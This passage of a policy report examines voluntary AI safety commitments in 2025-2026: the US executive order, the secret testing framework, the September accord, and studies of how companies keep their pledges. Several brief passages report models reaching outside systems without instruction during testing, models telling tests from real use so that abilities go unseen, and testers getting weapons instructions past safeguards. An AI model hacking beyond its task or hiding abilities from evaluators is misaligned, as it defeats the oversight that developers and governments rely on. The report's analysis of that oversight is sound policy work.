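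The groups also wrote that early access carries the power to deny or restrict public access to a model. The executive order gives officials no such power. A developer might still hesitate to launch a model after the NSA objected privately, and only someone who has read the framework can say whether it covers that case.

The framework's text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy was suing for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Officials had blacked out nearly all of an early 132-page release of records (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

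On 30 October the government refused to release 30 more records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The refusal produced an index of the records, in which Bot Mutiny, a small news site, found an entry for a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

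The government withheld that document on three grounds: classification, secrecy under other laws, and the exemption that protects privileged communications inside the government. The third ground is hard to apply if the document is the final text, because officials had already discussed the framework with outside companies. A court may have to settle the question. In early November, three months after the White House called the framework final, the public still could not read a commitment that some of the largest AI companies had reportedly accepted.

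### The accord of September 2026

Trump handled the next arrangement differently, meeting AI executives at the White House on 29 September and posting their agreement on his social media site the same day. He called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball reports the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, so the accord is not about a future system that surpasses people at everything.

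Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign, and neither did Amazon, which signed the White House commitments of 2023. Nvidia is unusual among the signatories because it is best known for selling chips to the other five, though it also develops models.

The document is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. On the other, companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to four layers of control, which are set out by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

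1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends. It does this during both training and deployment. The risks it watches for include cyber, biological and chemical threats, and it must see that models don't hack into or use technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
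3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The structure resembles the way large companies check their accounts. A finance department keeps the books, internal auditors review its work, an outside firm reviews it again, and a committee of directors hears from all of them. These layers are useful when managers have reasons to overlook bad news. If a model under test finds a way onto the internet and the monitoring software misses it, the staff who built the software may not notice or may not want to report the failure. The accord therefore assigns two other groups to look for such failures and a third to insist on repairs.

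Financial auditors work from detailed accounting standards, and nothing comparable exists here yet. The companies agreed only to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Until those standards exist, each auditor has to decide what counts as an adequate control, and the word "alignment" is little help. The four layers also set no threshold at which a company must hold a model back, so the accord leaves that decision to the company. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing.

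The wording on unintended hacking is a response to disclosures by three of the six signatories that their models had reached outside systems during testing. It makes the companies responsible for what a model does without instructions, as well as for what criminals might do with it.

Trump offered the accord as a substitute for new rules, although its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". He told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency that would naturally bring a deception claim against a signatory.

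The executives avoided calling the accord a complete solution. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as "a start". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the technology carried very real risks and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

Outside reactions were mixed. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should rely so heavily on self-policing, given the recent hacking incidents. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Londono saw in it a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.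 Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies already did some of what they were promising, or had promised it before.

Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the accord, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise. His AI task force has since set a deadline for the external auditor, one of the four layers, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

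### Did the accord widen the commitments or deepen them?

The accord broadened the commitments somewhat, but it deepened them more. The table shows how it differs from the other arrangements in the risks it covers and who does the checking.

| Arrangement | Risks named in public | When the checks happen | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | "National security" risks; the center's mission lists cyber, biological and chemical | Before and after release | CAISI and experts from other agencies |
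| Executive Order 14409 | Cyberattack | Before trusted partners receive the model | The NSA and other agencies |
| August framework | Cyberattack in one account, undefined national security risks in another | Up to 30 days before release | Officials from several agencies |
| September accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; alignment; unintended hacking | During training and deployment | The company, an outside auditor and a board committee |

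The accord covers two kinds of weapons risk that the executive order does not. Its main expansion is to include the model's own behavior, which is not part of CAISI's published mission. In 2023 the companies had already promised to test whether new models could copy themselves or control physical systems, but those were tests of ability, while the accord also covers behavior.

The word "alignment" could widen the accord further. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager is presumably not behaving as its developer intended, so an auditor could, with some support from the text, treat the failure as an alignment problem. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the signatories meant this, and a company that wanted a narrow audit could easily point out that the risks they listed are about security.

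The accord more clearly deepens the commitments, even for a company that was already testing for the same risks. In the 2023 pledge, companies committed to red-teaming before release. Under the accord, they must keep monitoring through training and deployment, and someone independent must check whether the monitoring works.

In other ways the accord commits developers to less than earlier arrangements did. It has no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds, and it is the only arrangement in the table in which no government employee examines a model. The auditors report to the board, and Mascellino describes no duty to publish their findings or send them to the government. A developer that has signed both the accord and a CAISI agreement faces two separate checks, and outsiders might not see the results of either.

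As far as their contents are public, none of the four arrangements includes steps for developers to take on discrimination, privacy, children's safety or jobs. The administration has made demands outside national security by other means. In July 2025 Trump barred federal agencies from using AI models with what the White House calls "ideological biases or social agendas", which puts pressure on developers through government purchasing. Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day of the accord Trump also told the press that the executives had agreed to calm local opposition to data centers by giving more money to schools or reducing energy costs. The agreement he described is not among the accord's four steps, so no auditor or board committee is assigned to check it.

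## Why did governments settle on a few security risks?

There are three likely explanations for why governments concentrated on weapons and hacking. Those risks may suit voluntary testing better than other harms. They may have been the only ones both American parties would back. Or the companies, whose consent every voluntary arrangement needs, may have preferred a short list. There is some evidence for all three, but none explains the whole record.

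### Five conditions for a tractable risk

A tractable risk is one with a known path to harm, a workable test and a safeguard the developer can apply. For an agreement between a developer and a government, it helps to spell this out as five conditions:

1. People know the path from capability to harm. If a model can find a flaw in a bank's software that the bank doesn't know about, it is obvious how a thief could use it.
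2. Someone can run a test before release, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back.
3. A threshold triggers action. At some agreed result, the developer must add safeguards, delay the release or at least tell someone.
4. The government holds information the company can't get elsewhere, such as classified data on how foreign states attack networks. This gives the company a reason to let officials in.
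5. The developer can apply a safeguard alone, without waiting for employers, schools or rival companies to change what they do.

The table applies these conditions to five harms. The ratings are this report's own analysis, and some of them are debatable.

| Harm | Known path | Test before release | Threshold for action | Government-only information | Safeguard the developer can apply alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
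| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes, on practice networks | Partly: the NSA's threshold leads only to a voluntary review | Yes | Partly: users get around it |
| Biological weapons | Partly: a novice may still fail in the laboratory | Partly | Partly: each company sets its own | Yes | Partly: users get around it |
| Harm to teenage users | Partly: it varies greatly between users | Partly: simulated chats miss effects that build over months | No | No | Mostly, in the developer's own app |
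| Job loss | Partly: it depends on employers | No | No | Partly: payroll and tax records, after the fact | No |
| Biased decisions | Yes | Mostly: results also depend on how customers use the model | No | No | Partly |

Voluntary commitments are best suited to cyberattack and least suited to job loss. Nobody can tell from examining a model how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs to it, and a developer that refused to sell to their employers would probably just lose the sale to a competitor.

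The core security risks differ most clearly from the others in the column on government information. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers argued that only governments could run national security evaluations, because testers need "very sensitive knowledge". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives a similar example from the United States, where the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. A company can hire psychologists to assess risks to its teenage users, but it needs the government's help to test for risks that involve classified information.

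Secret information explains why government testers spend their time on security, but not why governments stopped asking companies to test for other harms themselves, as the White House had asked them to do in 2023.

A clear path to harm and a good test don't easily explain why CAISI's mission names biological weapons but not bias, because bias meets both criteria at least as well. A tester can give a model the same job application hundreds of times, half under a man's name and half under a woman's, and compare the scores before the model goes on sale. Canada's code already asks for tests of this kind.

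In a 2023 paper, the founders of the British institute also made "societal impacts", including psychological harm, loss of privacy and discrimination, one of four early priorities for evaluation. Because these harms are hard to test for in advance, they proposed to study them partly after release, using incident reports and data on how people use the models.

### Where weapons and hacking fall short

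The core security risks don't fully meet the five conditions either, and biology is the clearest example. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems they could solve at a computer. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. An official who saw only these results might conclude that AI had made amateurs capable of dangerous laboratory work.

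*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week study in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them could use leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other half had the ordinary internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

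The models may still have helped. The AI group generally got further through the procedures and did better on four of the five tasks, though none of those four differences was statistically significant across all participants. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Models have improved a great deal since then. But in 2025, at least, a high score on a computer test was weak evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory.

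Hacking tests are closer to real attacks, because both take place on computers, but a test score still doesn't convert directly into a risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes one way to convert it. The researchers break an attack, such as ransomware aimed at a small business, into steps. They choose a test for each step (a coding test for writing the malware, for example) and estimate how a model's score should change the risk at that step. They also assume that attackers can use all of the model's dangerous abilities. The final figure therefore depends on several judgments as well as on the test scores.

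Risk thresholds are also unsettled. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats setting one as a decision under uncertainty. One of its candidate thresholds is whether a model can devise new attacks that a skilled human attacker would consider effective, and determining that takes some judgment.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *Our Research Agenda*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, says that quick automated tests often miss the upper limit of a model's hacking ability, so the institute also has experts probe it by hand. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

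The safeguards do not reliably prevent misuse. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its staff got AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can train the model to stop refusing such requests.

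So governments accepted imperfect tests and safeguards for weapons and hacking, probably because one failure could do so much harm. None of the five conditions measures severity, but the AI Security Institute considers it when it chooses which risks to study, along with whether the most advanced models make a risk much worse and whether a government-backed body is best placed to work on solutions. These criteria favor weapons over bias more clearly than ease of testing does, since bias isn't confined to advanced models.

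### Two institutes change their names

Politics better explains the treatment of bias. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

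Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate. The Independent recalled that Rishi Sunak, prime minister when the institute opened, had promised it would explore everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. The newspaper's article *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" by the change.

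Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, to explain the change. He said the new name matched "public expectations" of such a body, and that his department was already dealing with bias through other programs, such as a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. He didn't argue that bias was too hard to test for.

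The institute's later research agenda also suggests that British officials were not choosing harms by how easy they were to test for. The agenda includes threats to the economy from changes in the labor market, the emotional bonds that people form with chatbots, and whether AI advice on health and relationships leaves users better or worse off. All of these are harder to test for than bias, which officials dropped. But the agenda is a research program, and studying a harm requires much less of developers than a commitment on it would.

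Kyle may have had an American audience in mind. He spoke days after an international AI summit in Paris, and Fortune (2025) found "a very similar note" in his remarks and in the new US administration's impatience with caution. The timing alone doesn't prove that the US influenced the decision, but bias and free speech were sensitive subjects in Washington, as Lutnick's complaint about censorship soon showed.

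That complaint accompanied the American renaming in June 2025, which was more openly political. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The renamed center would guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Bias can also be demonstrated, for example by swapping the names on job applications, so demonstrability can't be the only reason the center's list of risks is so short.

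Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation and speed. But Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the survival of the institute's core mission reflected support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

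The history of the executive orders fits both readings. President Biden's October 2023 order, in the text published by govinfo, listed biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among AI's "most pressing security risks". It also covered privacy, discrimination and disruption to jobs, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in his June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, but describes an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security.

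Democrats supported the narrow review that remained. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the June order but scolded the administration for having to redo "something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The White House gave a political reason for keeping the review narrow, saying that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

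Support from both parties can't be the whole explanation, because the parties agree on other things too. In CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams call opposition to data centers a rare point of bipartisan agreement. The parties also agreed on child safety during the midterm campaigns, yet neither concern produced a federal testing agreement.

### Mythos and the June order

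The threshold in the June 2026 order covers only cyber capabilities. An event two months earlier explains this better than tractability or politics do, since biological weapons were already in CAISI's mission and neither party objected to testing for them.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. The company gave access only to selected partners, such as large technology firms and banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. OpenAI soon showed its own group of selected users a model with similar abilities.

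Officials then considered going much further than they eventually did. By early May, Mythos had reportedly prompted the administration to consider a mandatory review before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested something like the approval process for new medicines. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent was complaining that the White House's cyber director was moving too slowly.

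Several features of the order fit this history. The Treasury runs the clearinghouse for software flaws, although most of the government's cyber expertise lies elsewhere. Mehta and Williams attribute this to worries about banks and to Bessent's own role. The early release to "trusted partners" resembles what Anthropic was already doing with Mythos. Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the order as an attempt to give defenders a window of opportunity.

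Such a window also helps more against hacking than against biological weapons. A bank can fix a lot of software in a month, but a month's warning that a model can help people make a pathogen wouldn't give anyone time to develop a vaccine. Even without Mythos, there would have been some reason to design this procedure around cyberattacks.

The September accord, which includes a promise about unintended hacking, came about in a similar way. Duball traces the safety push behind it to the hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack.

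In both cases officials could point to a particular model and a particular kind of damage. A breach has a date and a victim who can complain. Job losses from AI usually take the form of openings that employers never advertise, which makes an urgent meeting about them harder to justify.

### What the companies wanted

Companies had good reason to prefer commitments limited to a few security risks. Hardly any customers ask a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus, so blocking the question would lose them little business. Protecting teenagers might require age checks or limits on long conversations, which would affect the main consumer product every day. But having this motive isn't evidence that companies pressed for a narrow list, or that governments adopted one because of such pressure.

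The best evidence of their influence concerns the length of the government's review. An earlier draft of the June order gave officials 90 days with a new model, and technology executives objected. The version Trump signed gave officials 30. Mehta and Williams found the two texts otherwise largely similar, and Ferren writes that the final order kept most of the draft's structure. The documented pressure therefore shortened the review but didn't change which risks it covered.

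Companies had a chance to argue about which risks to cover. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly briefed the leading developers before the order came out. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the administration saw early industry support as central to the framework's success. What the companies said in those briefings isn't public.

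AI companies may have had more influence earlier, by writing the documents that governments built on. CSET points out that the companies' own safety frameworks deal only with severe harm. OpenAI's, for example, concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks and on AI that improves itself. The Seoul commitments of 2024 drew on such frameworks, and a government that starts from a company's document is likely to end up with a similar list of risks. But the frameworks drew on research by civil society, so the companies didn't come up with the list entirely on their own.

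In 2023 most of the leading developers signed a pledge that also covered bias, privacy and children, which suggests that companies weren't trying to avoid every subject other than security. Security duties can also burden companies. The June order can delay a company's most valuable product and gives officials access to an unreleased model. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

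Critics have suggested that security testing is good for business. Ronald Lewis of the software security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part makes a company look responsible and increases demand for security products. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, noted that the British renaming followed a series of announcements by AI companies about national security work. Companies might therefore welcome a focus on security, but this doesn't show that they caused it.

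### Matching the explanations to the record

Tractability best explains why there is no firm commitment on jobs, and why government testers concentrate on weapons and hacking, where they know things that companies don't. It doesn't explain why bias was left out. The British government dropped bias while keeping harder subjects, and Lutnick omitted it while complaining of censorship, so politics is the better explanation there. Politics also explains why the testing agreements outlasted the administration that first signed them.

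The June order dealt only with cyberattack because of Mythos, and the September accord covered uninstructed hacking because of the summer's breaches. Company pressure helps explain the 30-day limit. It is plausible but unproven that this pressure also affected which risks governments chose.

None of the explanations fits child safety well. Both parties care about it, developers control their own chatbots, and testers can simulate at least some of the dangerous conversations before release. But there is no agreed threshold for it, and no agency has secret knowledge to contribute. State legislatures were also already passing chatbot laws, which may have made a federal request seem less urgent.

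## Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

The record so far doesn't support the claim that AI companies are more likely to keep a few security promises than a long list that includes bias, privacy and children. That claim is one argument for asking little of them. In the most detailed study of the 2023 White House commitments, companies scored worst on a security promise, though the study measured what they had published, which can differ a good deal from what they had done. Several leading developers have since weakened their strictest promise, which was to stop work on a model they couldn't make safe.

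### How researchers scored the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledge's wording. For example, the promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses became two indicators: whether the company offers bounties or prizes for finding unsafe behavior, and whether its existing bug bounty program covers its AI systems. They judged each of the 16 signatories on every indicator, for a total of 480 judgments.

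Two researchers independently scored every company. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored press reports, leaks and outside analysis. A company got a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and no point if the documents were missing or unclear. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

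The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of frontier models. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged about 43%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better.

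The averages for the eight commitments varied far more than the overall figure suggests.

| Commitment | Average score | Behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | Companies that make no audio or images passed automatically; the seven that do averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 companies described what their models can do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Includes privacy and protecting children |
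| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 got a point for belonging to a government-run consortium |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had tested for every listed risk |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

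Two of these averages overstate how well the companies did. The watermarking score includes automatic passes, as noted in the table. The information-sharing score falls from 53% to about 38% without the point that every company got for joining the consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with what is now CAISI.

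The lowest figure, 17% for the security of model weights, rests on few judgments. It covers three indicators: a secure environment for storing and working with the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Across 16 companies, that makes 48 judgments, of which eight were passes. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI passed two indicators each, and Amazon and Google passed one each.

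The paper's text lists Palantir, a data analysis company, among the eleven companies that scored zero on weight security, but its tables give Palantir all three points. If the tables are right, ten companies scored zero and the average is 23%, which is still the lowest of the eight commitments.

### Are security promises better kept?

At face value, the scores contradict the idea that companies keep security promises best. The three lowest averages include two security promises, protecting model weights and rewarding people who report weaknesses. Red-teaming, the main promise on weapons and hacking, scored no higher than the promise to help with society's greatest challenges. Research on societal risks, the part of the pledge that covered privacy and children, scored about three times as high as protecting model weights.

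However, a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, because a thief could use the description. Apart from the public reports, the companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero may have had excellent security without disclosing it, and others had few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could harm security. But at least one company, they point out, had published enough to pass each of the three indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

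Companies also passed more easily on the vague promises. On "protecting children", the researchers gave a point for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against that goal. Meta passed because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which fight child sexual exploitation, although Wang and colleagues note that Meta's end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of such exploitation on its platform. At least ten of the 16 companies passed on privacy, and at least ten passed on protecting children. A pass shows that a company took a constructive step, but a parent would learn almost nothing from it about whether a chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old.

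The public reports offer a fairer comparison because the companies had promised to publish them. Seven companies discussed their models' effects on societal risks such as bias, and five published safety evaluations. The difference is small, and part of it may be because the pledge let companies withhold dangerous findings. Still, these counts do not suggest that companies take security promises more seriously than social ones.

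Whether companies keep a promise may depend less on its subject than on how much it demands of them and how clearly it is written. Every company described its models' capabilities, which companies also do to advertise. Most of those that make images or audio had adopted some form of watermarking or provenance data, where the pledge named a specific technical measure and an industry standard already existed. Only two companies, Google and Inflection, showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, which Wang and colleagues took to mean giving the teams enough resources or the authority to act on risks. This pledge may be harder to keep because a team with that authority can delay a product.

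Companies also judged themselves generously. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program without saying that it covered AI.

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from this. Commitments should be precise, stating a goal and what would count as evidence of reaching it. Governments should tailor them to each company, or at least to its role in the industry. The public should also be able to check them, for example through a report from each company six months after signing. Anthropic already had a web page listing what it had done on each commitment, although the researchers stress that the page doesn't prove those actions were sufficient.

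The September 2026 accord follows this advice only in part. It adds an outside auditor but has no known requirement to publish the audits, so a researcher trying to repeat the study could again lack evidence.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul?

The main Seoul commitment is easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

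Two of the other eight companies did respond to the promise. IBM summarized its existing rules for AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR doesn't count either as a framework for severe risks. The remaining six were 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that they include all three Chinese signatories.

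Two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had still not published a framework by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, and its index grades nine developers. Mistral may have shown regulators a framework that it hasn't made public, because it has signed the European code of practice, which requires developers of the riskiest models to give one to the EU's AI Office.

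Some companies have published frameworks that omit the thresholds or halting conditions they promised at Seoul. In December 2025, METR compared the twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By that count, fewer than a third of the signatories had put the central promise in writing a year and a half after the summit.

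A company can also write a framework without following it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Meta had put most of their policies and safeguards into practice by mid-2026, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. The institute relied partly on companies' survey answers, which it could not check.

A small minority of companies went beyond the security risks. METR records that Cohere's framework covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and that Nvidia's covers large-scale unlawful discrimination. Google DeepMind has added harmful manipulation to its own. The Seoul commitments didn't specifically include any of these harms, so the companies seem to have chosen them because of their own products or customers. Their frameworks show that developers can include some social harms in a safety framework.

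### How good are the frameworks?

The frameworks have received low marks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

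The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Nuclear engineers have had decades to learn how to estimate the chance of an accident, while AI developers are trying to plan for abilities their models don't have yet. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion. Each of those practices was already in some company's framework, so it is hard to argue that they are impossible.

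The widest gap was in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75%, but the median score was 20%. Most frameworks don't describe a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve got no points for internal audit. Banks and airlines have handled this part of risk management for years, so it requires no new science. The audits in the September 2026 accord address this weakness, at least for the companies that signed it.

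Some commitments in the frameworks are also worded so loosely that an outsider can't tell what would count as breaking them. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. Suppose a company writes that it "may consider" pausing if a model can help a novice build a weapon. It could release such a model after a short meeting and still have followed its framework.

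Stelling and colleagues graded companies' documents, so these scores don't measure how safely the companies behave. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The criteria were also designed for catastrophic risks, which may have lowered Cohere's score because its framework deals largely with more ordinary harms.

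The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were somewhat more generous to the leading companies. They gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. They complained of the same faults, including thresholds without numbers and too little independent oversight. OpenAI's leaders, for instance, can override its safety advisory group. The grades may reflect the graders' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

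Bengio and colleagues call the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management now in use, but say their effectiveness is uncertain. Few outsiders have checked whether companies follow them, partly because most of the frameworks are recent and no standard audit exists.

The best evidence that the frameworks affect what developers do is that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 after worrying test results. That is how the Seoul procedure is supposed to work. But these companies could still release their models, so the episode did not test their willingness to stop.

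Some of the other promises have also produced results since Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to tell each other about threats, flaws and worrying capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but it didn't say which companies had done so or what kind of information they shared. The agreement covers only national security and public safety, so the companies have carried out the 2023 promise to share information mainly in those areas.

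The much wider G7 code now has a reporting system, in which companies answer a questionnaire about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers. Bengio and colleagues count at least 20 developers that have taken part. The institute's index includes six developers based in G7 countries. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI submitted substantive reports, and Meta, Mistral and xAI submitted none.

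### Promises that companies weakened

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, in September 2023. Its central promise was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, in the third version of its policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful company stops while less careful competitors carry on, the dangerous model arrives anyway and the careful company has less influence over how people use it. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, none will stop.

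Although the new policy is weaker in some respects, Anthropic (2026) said it would make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. In effect, the company promised to tell people more about the risks while keeping more freedom to take them. It has since revised the policy three more times, most recently in May 2026, according to its own list of versions, so anyone checking whether it kept its word at a particular time must first find out which version applied.

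Opinions differ on whether this breaks a commitment. The commentator TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it does. In Anthropic's defense, the company wrote the policy before any government asked for one, announced the change openly and explained its reasons. But the Future of Life Institute describes the new policy as only a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. If that is accurate, the policy doesn't fit well with what Anthropic agreed to at Seoul, where the stopping rule made no exception for competitors' actions.

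Other companies have also weakened their commitments. The institute's reviewers say that OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier commitments to pause, and that Meta has also backed away from its commitments. Stelling and colleagues had already found weakened commitments in 2025, before Anthropic's change. They add that companies often revise a framework without explaining why, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is making a sensible correction or backing away from a commitment.

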